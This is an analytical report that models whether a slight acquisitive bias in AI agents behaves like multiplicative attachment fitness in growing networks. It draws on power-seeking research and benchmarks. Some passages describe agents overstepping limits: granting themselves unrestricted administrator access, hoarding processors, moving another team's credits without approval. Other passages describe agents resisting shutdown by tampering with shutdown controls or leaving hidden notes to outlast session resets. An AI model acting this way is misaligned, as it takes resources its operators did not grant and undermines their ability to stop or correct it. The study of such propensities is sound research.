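# Whether a slight acquisitive bias in an AI agent behaves like multiplicative attachment fitness

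## What is attachment fitness, and how could an AI agent have it?

Preferential attachment is a growth rule in which the chance of gaining the next unit of something is proportional to the amount already held. Network scientists use it to explain why a few web pages, film actors or research papers end up with a very large share of the links, co-stars or citations. Attachment fitness, a later addition to the rule, is a number for each node in a network that multiplies the node's chance of gaining new links. Two nodes with the same number of links can then grow at different speeds, and even a small difference can build up over a long time.

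AI agents are programs, now usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by running code, spending money, calling other software and dealing with other agents. Some take more than the task requires. An agent might request administrator rights to read one file, or keep rented processors after finishing the job. A slight but persistent tendency like this looks much like a fitness slightly above the average. Whether it also behaves like one is less clear and depends on what the network model assumes.

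### The rule without fitness

In 1999 the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, gave preferential attachment its best-known form. Their model starts with a handful of nodes. At every step one new node arrives and links itself to m of the nodes already there. The chance that it picks node i is

k_i / Σ_j k_j

where k_i is the number of links node i has (its degree) and the sum runs over all existing nodes.

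In a network of five nodes, A is linked to B, C, D and E, and B and C are also linked to each other. A has four links, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each, which makes ten link-ends. A sixth node, F, arrives with one link, which goes to A with probability 4/10, to B or C with probability 2/10 each, and to D or E with probability 1/10 each.

Suppose the link happens to land on D. D now has two of the twelve link-ends, so its chance of getting the next link rises to 2/12, about 17%. D is no better than E, and the two had the same chance before this link, but E's chance has now dropped to 1/12, about 8%.

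Barabási and Albert checked that the model needs both the arrival of new nodes and the preference for well-linked ones. When new nodes kept arriving but chose their links at random, very large hubs disappeared. When they kept the preference but fixed the number of nodes at N, every node had a link to every other after roughly N² steps. With both, a node's number of links grows on average as the square root of time, and the oldest nodes have the most links.

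### What fitness adds

That last result is the one that Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, set out to repair in 2001. In real networks newcomers do overtake. Some websites pass much older ones within a short time, and some papers collect more citations than the classics in their field. Bianconi and Barabási therefore gave each node i a fitness η_i and changed the rule, so that node i gains the next link with probability

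η_i k_i / Σ_j η_j k_j

If every node has the same fitness, it cancels and the model reduces to the older rule. Only the ratios between fitnesses matter, since doubling every node's fitness changes nothing. We can therefore set an ordinary node's fitness to 1 and the favoured node's to 1 + s, where s is its advantage.

Before F arrives, if D has a fitness of 1.1 and the other four nodes have a fitness of 1, D's chance of getting the next link rises from 10% to 1.1/10.1, or 10.9%. If A has the 1.1 instead, its chance rises from 40% to 4.4/10.4, or 42.3%. The same 10% fitness advantage adds 0.9 of a percentage point for a node with one link and 2.3 points for a node with four. An additive advantage of 0.1 would give A the drawing power of a node with 4.1 links, raising its chance only to 40.6%.

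Bianconi and Barabási described fitness as the ability "to compete for links at the expense of other nodes", giving as examples a person's social skills, the content of a web page and the talent of an actor. Their companion paper, *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, adds the quality of a company's products and its marketing. (*Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* also shows that under some distributions of fitness a single node keeps a fixed share of all links as the network grows, which is called condensation.) Barabási's textbook *Network Science* describes fitness as a knack for turning a random encounter into a lasting link. A web page's fitness, for example, summarises how readily others choose it, compared with equally well-connected pages. In none of these cases does fitness mean wanting links, which a web page cannot do, and it has nothing to do with biological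 fitness.

### Acquisitive bias, skill and luck

An acquisitive bias, by contrast, is the agent's own tendency to take or keep more resources than its assigned task needs. Resources here are money, computing power, access rights and attention, and an agent's holdings are the resources it controls at a given time. How much a task needs is often a matter of judgement. For example, an agent that reserves twice the memory it ends up using may just be careful.

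The closest concept in the testing literature is power-seeking. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that puts the model in the role of an autonomous system administrator, treats power-seeking as action outside the goal the human specified. The administrator works under the principle of least privilege, which allows only the access the job requires, so any further access counts as excess. The benchmark measures propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do).

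That distinction matters because skill alone can make holdings compound. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests a theory of agents that bet against one another in a pool, where the winners share the stakes. All the agents face the same odds, so the odds cancel in a comparison of any two agents. The theory therefore predicts that the difference between their wealth's growth rates equals the difference in how much they know about the outcome. Under this theory, wealth drifts to the best-informed agent, and the derivation does not involve greed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which capable agents earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable still.

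An agent can also have an acquisitive bias without skill. For example, it might hoard processors it has no use for and pay rent on them, so that the bias slows its growth. An agent's rate of gain is therefore poor evidence either way about whether it has the bias.

Fitness also differs from luck. In the five-node network, D got ahead of E through one random draw, and preferential attachment then preserved the lead. That draw happened once and could have favoured E instead, whereas a fitness of 1.1 tilts every later draw toward the same node. The two can look identical in a single history, so telling them apart requires either many repetitions or examining what the agent requests, keeps and hands back.

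### Why an agent might have such a bias

The standard argument is that resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot in *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013). The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both, although nobody told it to seek money. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

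*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that adding options can never lower the best result an agent can expect, as long as the additions are free and leave the old options unchanged. But real acquisition takes time, costs money and may provoke a response.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out what can be predicted about an agent that maximises expected utility and has goals picked at random. He measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that it can bring about. If a resource widens that range in every direction, the agent will almost surely prefer to have it, and will take some small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to being such resources, though Tarsney admits that treating them this way "involves quite a bit of idealization".

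Most real choices, however, give an agent some options and take away others, and then power may give no ranking at all. In his example, there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first option, which avoids it for certain rather than 5/6 of the time. An agent that only wants one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3. Without knowing an agent's goals, nobody can say which option it is more likely to take.

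Tarsney concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal, one that agents with very different aims would share, has "an element of truth" but perhaps "limited predictive utility". The idea predicts most about an agent with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents. This report's question concerns the second situation, where an agent has a slight edge among many rivals, so the idea may be of limited help in answering it.

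Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that something's usefulness does not show that an agent will pursue it, or how far. He says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. His argument does not rule out the far weaker claim that an agent has a slight acquisitive bias. However, the literature on convergent goals provides no basis for deciding whether s is 0.1, 0.001 or zero.

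A bias can also arise without strategic reasoning. Thorstad recounts a known case in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a modern language model would make such a crude mistake, and he may be right. But a mild habit of over-collecting is harder to rule out by argument, and only experiments can measure its rate.

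### The analogy, term by term

| Growing network | Population of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Node | Agent |
| One link-end at a node | One unit of resource, such as a dollar or an hour of computing |
| Degree, k | Holdings |
| Fitness, η | 1 + s for a biased agent, 1 for an unbiased one |
| New node with its m links | Newly deployed agent with its starting resources |
| Newcomer's choice of where to link | Whatever process hands out the next unit |

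Two of these rows fit badly. A link has two ends, so each new node in the model adds 2m link-ends, keeps m of them and spreads the other m over the existing nodes. Taken literally, the mapping would give new agents half of all new resources as their starting stake. But a dollar has only one owner, and nothing about deploying agents fixes the new agents' share at half.

The other difficulty is that an acquisitive agent takes new units itself, whereas in the network the newcomer chooses where to attach and fitness describes how attractive the older nodes are. Acquisitiveness is equivalent to fitness only if it raises the agent's chance of getting each new unit by a constant factor. A grasping agent might well put others off and end up with a fitness below 1.

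Borrowing the model's results also means borrowing its assumptions, of which five matter here:

- Gains are proportional to holdings. Between two equally fit agents, the one with twice the computing power wins the next unit twice as often. Barabási and Albert's simulations produced their characteristic pattern of hubs only when the proportionality was exact.
- The edge multiplies. A biased agent draws 1 + s times as strongly as an unbiased one with the same holdings, whether those holdings are large or small.
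- The trait is fixed at birth, and each node draws its own independently from a common distribution. Bianconi and Barabási concede in a note that real fitness can change, as when an actor stops acting. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, and thousands of agents may be copies of one model.
- Nothing is ever lost. A link stays where it landed. Agents spend money, and their leases on computers run out. *Evolving Networks Created by Preferential Attachment and Decay* (2026) adds decay to models of this family, which changes the process itself.
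- Newcomers keep arriving at a constant rate, one per step with m links each, so the total to be shared grows steadily and never runs out.

### Has anyone applied the model to acquisitive agents?

Apparently not. Several groups have come close from one side or another.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let 100 language-model agents form a network while answering questions and debating. The agents belonged to two types, which differed in base model, size or system prompt. Some types became steadily more central, and these were not always the more capable ones. But the links are communication (tokens, rounds of exchange, reasoning effort), and neither type has an acquisitive trait. Part of the feedback is also built into the protocol, which picks a type with a probability that rises with the communication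 that type has already accumulated, then picks an agent within it at random. The agents decide only how strong each connection should be. An earlier study, *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), compared two kinds of network, one in which language models chose the attachments and one grown by the classical rule. It also involved links and no resources.

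Outside the laboratory, *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) maps who trusts whom among 626 agents on a network called Pilot Protocol. The most common number of trust links was three, the average was about six, and one agent had 39. Calin describes this lopsided pattern as "consistent with preferential attachment", but it is also consistent with other explanations. The data are a single snapshot from February 2026, and Calin leaves the choice between preferential attachment and fitness models to future work.

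The network's operator, Pilot Protocol, has been less cautious. Its undated blog post, *Preferential Attachment in AI Agent Trust Graphs*, names the Bianconi–Barabási model and treats fitness as response speed, reliability and uptime, which are measures of skill. But it describes the chance of a connection as proportional to degree "plus some fitness factor", whereas the Bianconi–Barabási model multiplies degree by fitness. The post is weak evidence because it estimates no fitness values and its figures conflict with Calin's. It counts nine agents with more than 25 links where Calin counts three, and it lists six capability tags for the most connected agent, which has none in Calin's data.

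Only one source, PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, ties something like acquisitiveness to accumulated standing. It looked at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and found that 65 authors of posts flagged as power-seeking held 64% of all upvotes. But the sample was the site's 1,000 most upvoted posts, so every author in it was already popular, and only 16 of the 93 flagged posts were about seeking resources.

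The analogy is therefore a hypothesis that connects established mathematics to scattered observations. It can be stated as a testable prediction that, if two agents have equal skill and equal holdings, the biased one gains the next unit 1 + s times as often as the other, regardless of how much they both hold.

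## How much does a small fitness advantage bring in the network model?

A small fitness advantage brings little as long as new nodes keep arriving. A node that is 5% more likely to gain the next link than an otherwise equal node soon holds more links, and those attract further links. The advantage compounds slowly, though, and new nodes keep diluting it. If no new nodes arrive, the same 5% eventually gives the favoured side almost all the links, although that can take far longer than any real system lasts.

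### How fast a node grows

Bianconi and Barabási derive the growth law by treating a node's number of links as a smooth quantity that rises at its expected rate. One node arrives per step, so the time t is also the number of nodes. Each newcomer brings m links, and node i wins each of them with the probability given by the fitness rule, so

dk_i/dt = m η_i k_i / Σ_j η_j k_j

The sum at the bottom is awkward because it depends on every other node. Bianconi and Barabási guess that it grows in proportion to the network, as C·m·t for some constant C, and then check that the guess is consistent. With it, the equation becomes

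dk_i/dt = (η_i/C) · k_i/t

and a node that arrives at time t_i with m links grows as

k_i = m (t/t_i)^(η_i/C)

To find C, add up the links. Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so averaging the growth law over all arrival times gives nodes of fitness η an average of mC/(C − η) links each. Weighting these averages by η and by the fitness distribution ρ(η), and multiplying by the t nodes, turns the awkward sum into

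C·m·t ∫ ρ(η) η/(C − η) dη

This matches the guess exactly when

∫ ρ(η) η/(C − η) dη = 1

C must be larger than the highest fitness, η_max, because otherwise some node would gain links as fast as the whole network does. Bianconi and Barabási also show that C is at most 2η_max.

If every node has a fitness of 1, the integral is 1/(C − 1), so C = 2 and every node grows with exponent 1/2, the same square-root growth as in the older model without fitness.

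### What a 5% edge brings

Suppose half of all newcomers have a fitness of 1.05 and the other half have a fitness of 1. (The figures in this example come from solving the published equations, not from a published simulation.) The condition on C becomes

0.5 × 1.05/(C − 1.05) + 0.5 × 1/(C − 1) = 1

which gives C ≈ 2.051. The two terms on the left are also the two groups' shares of incoming links, so the biased half receives about 52.4% and the unbiased half about 47.6%.

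A node with a 5% fitness advantage receives about 10% more incoming links on average. Half of the difference comes directly from the advantage. The other half arises because biased nodes have about 5% more links in total, and nodes with more links receive new ones at a higher rate. The compounding stops there because every new node starts with the same m links, whatever its type.

If only 1% of newcomers are biased, C is about 2.001 and the biased nodes receive about 1.1% of incoming links, which is again roughly a tenth more than their share of newcomers.

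These shares stay constant as the network grows. In *First to Market is not Everything* (2007), Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved this for any finite number of fitness levels, in a network where each newcomer brings one link. Their formula counts all link-ends, including the ones newcomers bring, and gives the biased half 51.2% of them. Excluding the newcomers' own link-ends gives 52.4% again. Any departure from these shares shrinks quickly, roughly as one over the square root of the network's size.

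The biased node does a little better when compared with a single unbiased node of the same age, because the ratio of their links, (t/t_i)^(s/C), never stops growing. Here s is the fitness advantage of 0.05. Once the network has grown a millionfold since both arrived, the unbiased node has about 842 times its starting links and the biased one about 1,179 times, a ratio of 1.4. The network would have to grow about two trillionfold for the biased node to have twice as many links as the unbiased one.

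This is hard to reconcile with the usual summary of the model. Growth and preferential attachment do eventually turn slightly fitter web pages into much bigger ones, as *Network Science* says, but the fitness differences in the book's own data are not small in the sense used here. The book fits an exponential curve to the distribution of fitness across web pages, based on the 6.5% of pages whose links changed enough to measure. Two draws from an exponential distribution differ by more than a factor of two in two cases out of three.

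In the Bianconi-Barabási model, a node's number of links grows as a power of time, with an exponent equal to its fitness divided by a constant C. When fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C ≈ 1.255. As the network grows a millionfold, a node of fitness 1 then outgrows a node of fitness 0.5 by a factor of about 250, while a 5% fitness advantage gives a factor of 1.4.

### Age and luck

Two agents rarely start at the same moment, and a modest head start can outweigh a small fitness advantage for a long time. If a biased node arrives when the network is 10% larger than it was when an unbiased node arrived, the growth law implies that the biased node catches up after the network has grown by a further factor of 1.1^20, or almost seven. If the network has doubled before the biased node arrives, that factor is 2^20, or about a million. The exponent is 1/s, so halving the fitness advantage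 squares these factors.

The growth law also describes only averages, and individual nodes vary widely around them. Mailler, Mörters and Senkevich (2019), in *Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times*, account for this variation by moving the model into continuous time. In effect, each link-end brings its node new links at random times, at a rate equal to the node's fitness. Each node then grows almost independently of the others. Its size is its average growth multiplied by a random factor, which its first few links largely determine.

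When newcomers bring one link each, that random factor follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the biased node is ahead of its unbiased twin after the network has grown a millionfold is then 1.4/2.4, or 58%. Luck matters less if both nodes start with many links, because early random gains then average out.

Arriving early matters even when fitness varies a great deal. Mailler and colleagues' formulas imply that, with fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest node in a network of a million usually arrived when the network had about ten nodes. Fitter nodes appear later, but most have not had time to benefit from their advantage.

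### What happens without newcomers

Now suppose that no new agents arrive, and that each new unit of resource goes to one of the existing agents under the same rule. Let B be the total holdings of the biased group and U the total of the unbiased group. Their expected gains are in the ratio (1 + s)B to U, so B's percentage growth is always 1 + s times U's. This means that

B/B_0 = (U/U_0)^(1+s)

where B_0 and U_0 are the starting amounts. The ratio of B to U rises without limit, so the biased group's share tends to one.

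With s = 0.05, the biased group's share still grows slowly. If the two groups start level, the biased group has about 66% of total holdings after the total has grown a millionfold. The total must grow by a factor of about 6 × 10^19 for the group to reach 90%. A biased group that starts with 1% has about 2% after millionfold growth, and reaches half only after the total has grown by a factor of roughly 10^40.

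This set-up is a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with extra balls of the same colour. *A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) gives a short proof for an urn where one colour brings more extra balls per draw than the other. The proof gives each ball its own random clock, so the two colours become separate populations growing exponentially at different rates, and the faster-growing colour comes to far outnumber the other.

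An agent with higher fitness is drawn more often, which is slightly different from getting more per draw. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) covers that case too. After n draws, the favoured colour has grown in proportion to n and the other only in proportion to n^(1/(1+s)), which confirms the exponent above. The constant multiplying n^(1/(1+s)) is random, so early luck permanently affects how much the less fit colour ends up with, but not which colour wins.

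A small fitness advantage can change how long the win takes. In *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014) studied when two agents competing under this rule tie for the last time, after which one leads for good. If the agents are equally fit, the chance that a tie is still to come after t units falls as t^(−1/2), so waiting ten times longer cuts it by about two thirds.

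If the fitter agent has a 5% edge and starts with a single unit, the chance of a further tie after time t falls no faster than t^(−0.05), so waiting ten times longer cuts it by only about a tenth. The chance falls this slowly because an unbiased agent with a lucky start can lead for a very long time before it eventually loses that lead, which Jiang and colleagues call the "struggle of the fittest". Between equally fit agents, a lucky leader usually stays ahead. If gains did not depend on holdings, a 5% edge would at least halve the chance of a further tie about every 2,300 units.

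### How many newcomers does it take?

The network model and the closed group are two ends of a range. Newcomers bring as many link-ends as existing nodes gain in the network, and none in the closed group. *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* (Dereich, Mailler and Mörters, 2016) analyses a family of models in which the ratio of these two quantities can vary, so its equation also covers the cases in between.

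The table, calculated from that equation, gives the long-run share of gains that goes to biased agents with a 5% edge. In every case, one existing agent gains one unit at each step, and each newcomer arrives with one unit. The cases differ in how often newcomers arrive.

| Units newcomers bring per unit existing agents gain | Biased share of gains if half of newcomers are biased | Biased share of gains if 1% of newcomers are biased |
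|---|---|---|
| 1 (the network model) | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 80% |
| 0 (closed group) | 100% | 100% |

The outcome changes most once the newcomers' contribution falls to about the size of the fitness advantage. Newcomers who contribute more than that dilute the bias faster than it can build up, but if they contribute less, even a rare type can end up with most of the gains.

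These are long-run shares, and they take much longer to reach in the lower rows. When newcomers bring 0.01 units, a tenfold growth in total holdings closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap, so a real population of agents might never get near the 80% share.

This ratio matters a good deal for AI agents because nothing fixes it at 1. An operator could deploy a new agent with a large budget or almost none.

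The table also assumes that newcomers arrive in fixed proportions of each type, regardless of what has happened to earlier agents. *Preferential attachment graphs with co-existing types of different fitnesses* (Jordan, 2018) drops that assumption. In its simplest model, a newcomer takes the type of a randomly chosen node among those it links to. The fitter type's share then tends to one, however small its fitness advantage. On average, its share follows the same path as in a closed group, so a type that starts with an equal share again reaches about 66% after millionfold growth.

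Newcomers therefore dilute a bias only if the mix of types among them does not depend on which types are succeeding. A company that deploys whichever kind of agent seems to be doing well would be following something like Jordan's copying rule.

Other rules for assigning a newcomer's type can reverse the result. In one of Jordan's examples, each newcomer links to three nodes and joins the less fit type if any of the three belongs to it. The less fit type then takes over, even if the other type is up to twice as fit. The assignment rule can therefore outweigh a fitness gap much larger than 5%.

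### When a few nodes keep a fixed share of everything

So far no single node has kept a fixed share of a growing network. Whether that can happen depends on the spread of fitness, and the literature distinguishes three phases.

When all fitnesses are equal, the oldest node has a first-mover advantage and is the largest, but as Bianconi and Barabási point out, its share of the links falls as t^(−1/2). After the network grows a millionfold, that share is a thousandth of what it was at the start.

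When fitnesses differ and the equation for C has a solution, the model is in the fit-get-rich phase. Fitter latecomers can overtake older, less fit nodes, but even the fittest node's share still falls, as t^(η_max/C − 1). In the 5% example, after the network grows a millionfold, a biased node's share falls to about 1/850 of its earlier value, compared with 1/1,000 if all nodes had equal fitness.

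The remaining phase is condensation, which occurs when the equation for C has no solution. The integral in that equation gets larger as C gets smaller, but C cannot go below the greatest fitness. If the integral is still too small when C reaches that limit, no value of C will do. The condition for condensation is therefore

∫ ρ(η) η/(η_max − η) dη < 1

*Structural properties of the implicit function defined by an integral self-consistency equation* (Viakhirev, 2026) proves that, for a family of smooth distributions, a solution exists exactly when this limiting integral is above 1, and that the solution is then unique.

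The integral is also the fraction of incoming links that nodes with fitness clearly below the maximum can absorb. If it is less than 1, the remaining links must go to nodes whose fitness is closer and closer to the maximum.

Dereich and colleagues, for example, simulate a network in which fitness lies between 0 and 1 with density 3(1 − η)². Most nodes then have low fitness and very few come close to 1. The integral is 1/2, so half of all incoming links go to a vanishingly small group of the fittest nodes. If fitness is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is infinite and no condensation occurs, because too many nodes are nearly as fit as the best.

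Condensation thus requires the very fittest nodes to be rare. If a fixed percentage of newcomers have the greatest fitness, however high that fitness is, the integral is infinite. Borgs and colleagues found no condensation with any finite number of fitness levels, which rules out condensation in a population with one biased and one unbiased type.

### How solid are these results?

The original derivation was heuristic. It assumed that the sum Σ η_j k_j approaches C·m·t, but that sum is random and depends on the network's whole history.

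Borgs and colleagues avoided the problem by representing the network as an urn with one colour for each combination of fitness and number of links, which let them use known theorems about urns with finitely many colours. For continuous fitness distributions, they bounded the network between simpler ones that those theorems cover. Their proof confirmed the phases and the condition for condensation.

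Dereich and Ortgiese (2013), in *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness*, showed that the result depends little on the details of the attachment rule. This matters for agents because no real market distributes resources by exactly the rule in the model. A newcomer can bring a fixed or random number of links. The main requirement is that a node's expected gain is proportional to its fitness times its weight, which they define as one plus the links it has received. The gains must also not vary too much, and one node's gain must not make another's more likely.

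The method starts with a rough upper limit on the average of fitness times weight, uses it to calculate a tighter limit, and repeats until the limit stops changing. The final value serves as C.

Dereich and colleagues proved that in condensation, the model's most unequal phase, the largest node's share of links tends to zero for the usual kinds of fitness distribution that allow condensation. This disproves, for these distributions, Bianconi and Barabási's claim that a single node keeps a fixed share. The fixed share belongs to a changing group of very fit nodes, in which newer and fitter members keep gaining on older ones.

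### Why slight differences cannot cause condensation

The published condition for condensation also shows how large the differences in fitness have to be. The derivation below starts from that condition and is not a theorem from these papers.

Condensation cannot occur if the greatest fitness is at most twice the least. In that case, every node satisfies η_max − η ≤ η_max − η_min ≤ η_min ≤ η, so η/(η_max − η) is at least 1. The integral is the average of this quantity over all nodes, so it is also at least 1, whereas condensation requires it to be below 1.

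If the least fit agents have a fitness of 1, the fittest would need a fitness above 2, an edge of over 100%. That is necessary but not sufficient, as the even spread of fitnesses between 0 and 1 shows. An edge of 5%, or of 50%, is too small in this model, however the fitnesses in between are distributed.

But the factor of two depends on how much newcomers bring. The same argument, applied to Dereich and colleagues' condition, gives a limit of 1 + r, where r is the ratio of what newcomers bring to what existing agents gain. In the network model r is 1, so the limit is 2. If newcomers bring only a hundredth as much as existing agents gain, the limit falls to 1.01, and a 5% spread no longer rules out condensation.

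Dereich and Ortgiese's version gives the same kind of limit. Each node starts with a weight of 1 and each new node adds λ links on average, so the limit is 1 + 1/λ, or 1.1 when λ is ten.

The result also depends on new nodes attaching to existing ones in proportion to fitness. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness*, Freeman and Jordan (2020) study a different rule, under which each new node attaches to the fittest node in a random sample of existing nodes, each drawn with probability proportional to its number of links. If the sample has more than two entries on average, condensation occurs. Single nodes then do hold a sizeable share of the whole network, each for a limited time before a fitter one displaces it.

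Under this rule only the ranking of fitnesses matters, so the fittest node on the list always wins, whether its advantage is 100% or 0.1%. A customer who shortlists three well-known agents and always hires the highest-ranked one would be following this rule.

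## Does an acquisitive bias multiply an agent's holdings or add to them?

The answer depends mainly on whether an agent's opportunities to gain grow with what it already holds. The results so far assumed a multiplicative advantage, where a node with a 5% advantage is 5% more likely than an equal-sized rival to gain the next link, however large the two are. An AI agent that takes slightly more than its tasks need does not necessarily have this kind of advantage. Suppose it pads every order for supplies by 5%, and its employer gives it the same number of orders each month regardless of its stockpile. The total it collects then stays 5% above what an honest agent would collect.

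### A model of one agent

An agent's rate of gain is the product of three quantities:

rate of gain = (opportunities per day) × (chance of taking one) × (size of the take)

Opportunities come from two sources. An operator may assign tasks at a steady rate, whatever the agent holds. Holdings also create opportunities, since an agent with more money can place more orders and one with more processors can run more paid jobs. The simplest formula that covers both is λ_0 + λ_1R opportunities per day, where R is the agent's holdings.

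Let q be an unbiased agent's chance of taking an opportunity times the size of its take. A biased agent takes more often, or takes more each time, so its product is (1 + s)q and

dR/dt = (1 + s) q (λ_0 + λ_1R)

No published study seems to apply this equation to acquisitive agents, but the equation itself is a standard one. Iyer (2020), in *Degree Distributions in Recursive Trees with Fitnesses*, uses a random version in which holdings rise one unit at a time, at rate c_1R + c_2. If the agent starts with R_0, its average holdings at time t are

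R(t) = (R_0 + c_2/c_1) e^(c_1t) − c_2/c_1

In the one-agent model, c_1 is (1 + s)qλ_1 and c_2 is (1 + s)qλ_0.

If every opportunity comes from holdings, λ_0 is zero and holdings grow as e^((1+s)qλ_1t). The ratio of a biased agent's holdings to an unbiased agent's is then e^(sqλ_1t), which rises without limit, so the bias multiplies. (In the network model the same effect appears as a power of the network's size, because the nodes there share a fixed number of new links per step.)

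If every opportunity comes from the operator, λ_1 is zero and holdings grow linearly, as R_0 + (1 + s)qλ_0t. The bias therefore only adds to holdings, and the ratio of a biased agent's holdings to an unbiased agent's approaches 1 + s without exceeding it.

Most real agents probably get some opportunities at a fixed rate and others in proportion to what they hold. Suppose an agent starts with nothing, receives 10 opportunities per day from its operator and gets one more per day for every 100 units it holds. An unbiased agent gains one unit per opportunity on average. The table shows how far an agent with a 5% bias gets ahead of the unbiased one. The bias may affect only some of the biased agent's opportunities, for instance if the operator checks assigned tasks closely and ignores the agent's own dealings.

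| Time | Bias affects all opportunities | Bias affects assigned tasks only | Bias affects opportunities from holdings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5.3% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 100 days | 8.1% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 days | 65% | 5% | 57% |

The bias in assigned tasks never gives the agent more than a 5% lead, even though it reinvests everything it takes. In Iyer's formula, that bias changes only the factor in front of the exponential, whereas a bias in the opportunities that come from holdings changes the exponent.

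Growth switches from one kind to the other around R = λ_0/λ_1, here 1,000 units, where the two sources supply the same number of opportunities. Well below that level, a multiplying bias is nearly impossible to distinguish from an additive one. After ten days, the fully biased agent has 111 units and the unbiased one has 105.

### When nothing builds up

Some agents lose their holdings after every task. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, each session of the company's web-based coding agent runs on its own isolated cloud machine, which Mistral deletes when the session ends. If an agent on such a machine reserved 5% more memory than it needed in every session, its operator would pay for 5% more memory, but the agent would start session 1,000 with the same resources it had at the start of session 1.

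Gains can still compound within a task. If a task lasts for a time T, the biased agent finishes it ahead by a factor of at most (1 + s)e^(sqλ_1T). The reset then erases this lead, so it can grow with the length of a task but not with the number of tasks.

A reset only works if it covers everything the agent could use later. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent resolves support tickets and should pass on information through an approved queue, but it can take a shortcut by leaving hidden notes for its own future sessions. In another, the agent has to finish its analyses before a virtual machine shuts down for good, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine usable. Both shortcuts would carry something past a reset,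 so an agent with an acquisitive bias could accumulate holdings in a setting where nothing would otherwise accumulate.

### Being chosen, taking and keeping

An agent can end up with more because others choose it, because it takes more, or because it gives less back. Attachment fitness describes only the first. Ergün and Rodgers, in *Growing Random Networks with Fitness*, suggest that a website's fitness could measure how many television commercials it has. This is close to acquisitiveness, since an agent could also advertise to win work it does not need.

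Acquisitiveness mostly concerns taking and keeping. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' budget task, an agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds, and it can take a shortcut by moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. How much it can take depends on the other team's balance and the agent's access, and hardly at all on the agent's own holdings, so an acquisitive bias here seems to add to those holdings rather than multiply them.

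Access rights are different, because one right can let an agent obtain others. One warning sign in *SysAdmin* is an agent giving itself unrestricted administrator access while creating a read-only account for an auditor. That access lets the agent take many more things later, so its opportunities grow with its holdings. The growth soon stops, though, because an agent with full control of a machine has no further rights to gain on it.

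When an agent is biased toward keeping resources, the amount it can hold back depends on how much it has. If it receives 10 units per day and returns 10% of its holdings each day, as it should, its holdings settle at 100 units. If it returns only 9%, they settle at about 111, so the bias again raises holdings by a fixed ratio. But if holdings earn more holdings, the units it holds back also earn, and the bias raises the growth rate. Keeping therefore multiplies holdings such as money in a trading account, but only adds to holdings such as idle processors.

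The channels can also work against each other. An agent that takes 5% more from each job but gets 8% fewer jobs, because customers notice, gains 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 times as much as an honest agent, so its fitness is below 1 even though its bias is positive.

### A head start that never widens

Many network models use a rule that lies between multiplying and adding. A node's drawing power is its number of links plus a constant of its own, a_i, so it gains the next link with probability

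(k_i + a_i) / Σ_j (k_j + a_j)

This is the additive advantage from the five-node example. Holdings still attract more holdings under this rule, but this advantage does not grow with them.

The growth law is easier to derive than the one for multiplicative fitness, because the sum at the bottom does not depend on which nodes win. Every step adds 2m link-ends and one new node, whose constant is ā on average. At time t the sum is therefore about (2m + ā)t, and each of the m new links reaches node i with the probability above, so

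dk_i/dt = m (k_i + a_i) / ((2m + ā) t)

Because a_i never changes, k_i + a_i grows exactly as fast as k_i. A node that arrives at time t_i with m links therefore follows

k_i + a_i = (m + a_i) (t/t_i)^β, where β = m/(2m + ā)

The exponent β contains only the average constant, so it is the same for every node. For two nodes of equal age the growth factor cancels, which leaves

(k_1 + a_1)/(k_2 + a_2) = (m + a_1)/(m + a_2)

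Suppose both nodes start with one link, and their constants are 0.05 and 0. The ratio of their drawing powers is 1.05 at the start and still 1.05 after the network has grown a millionfold, whereas a multiplying edge of 5% would have raised it to 1.4. The gap in the number of links widens as both nodes grow, but the favoured node's proportional advantage does not. That advantage is smaller when the nodes start with more links. If both start with ten, the ratio is only 1.005.

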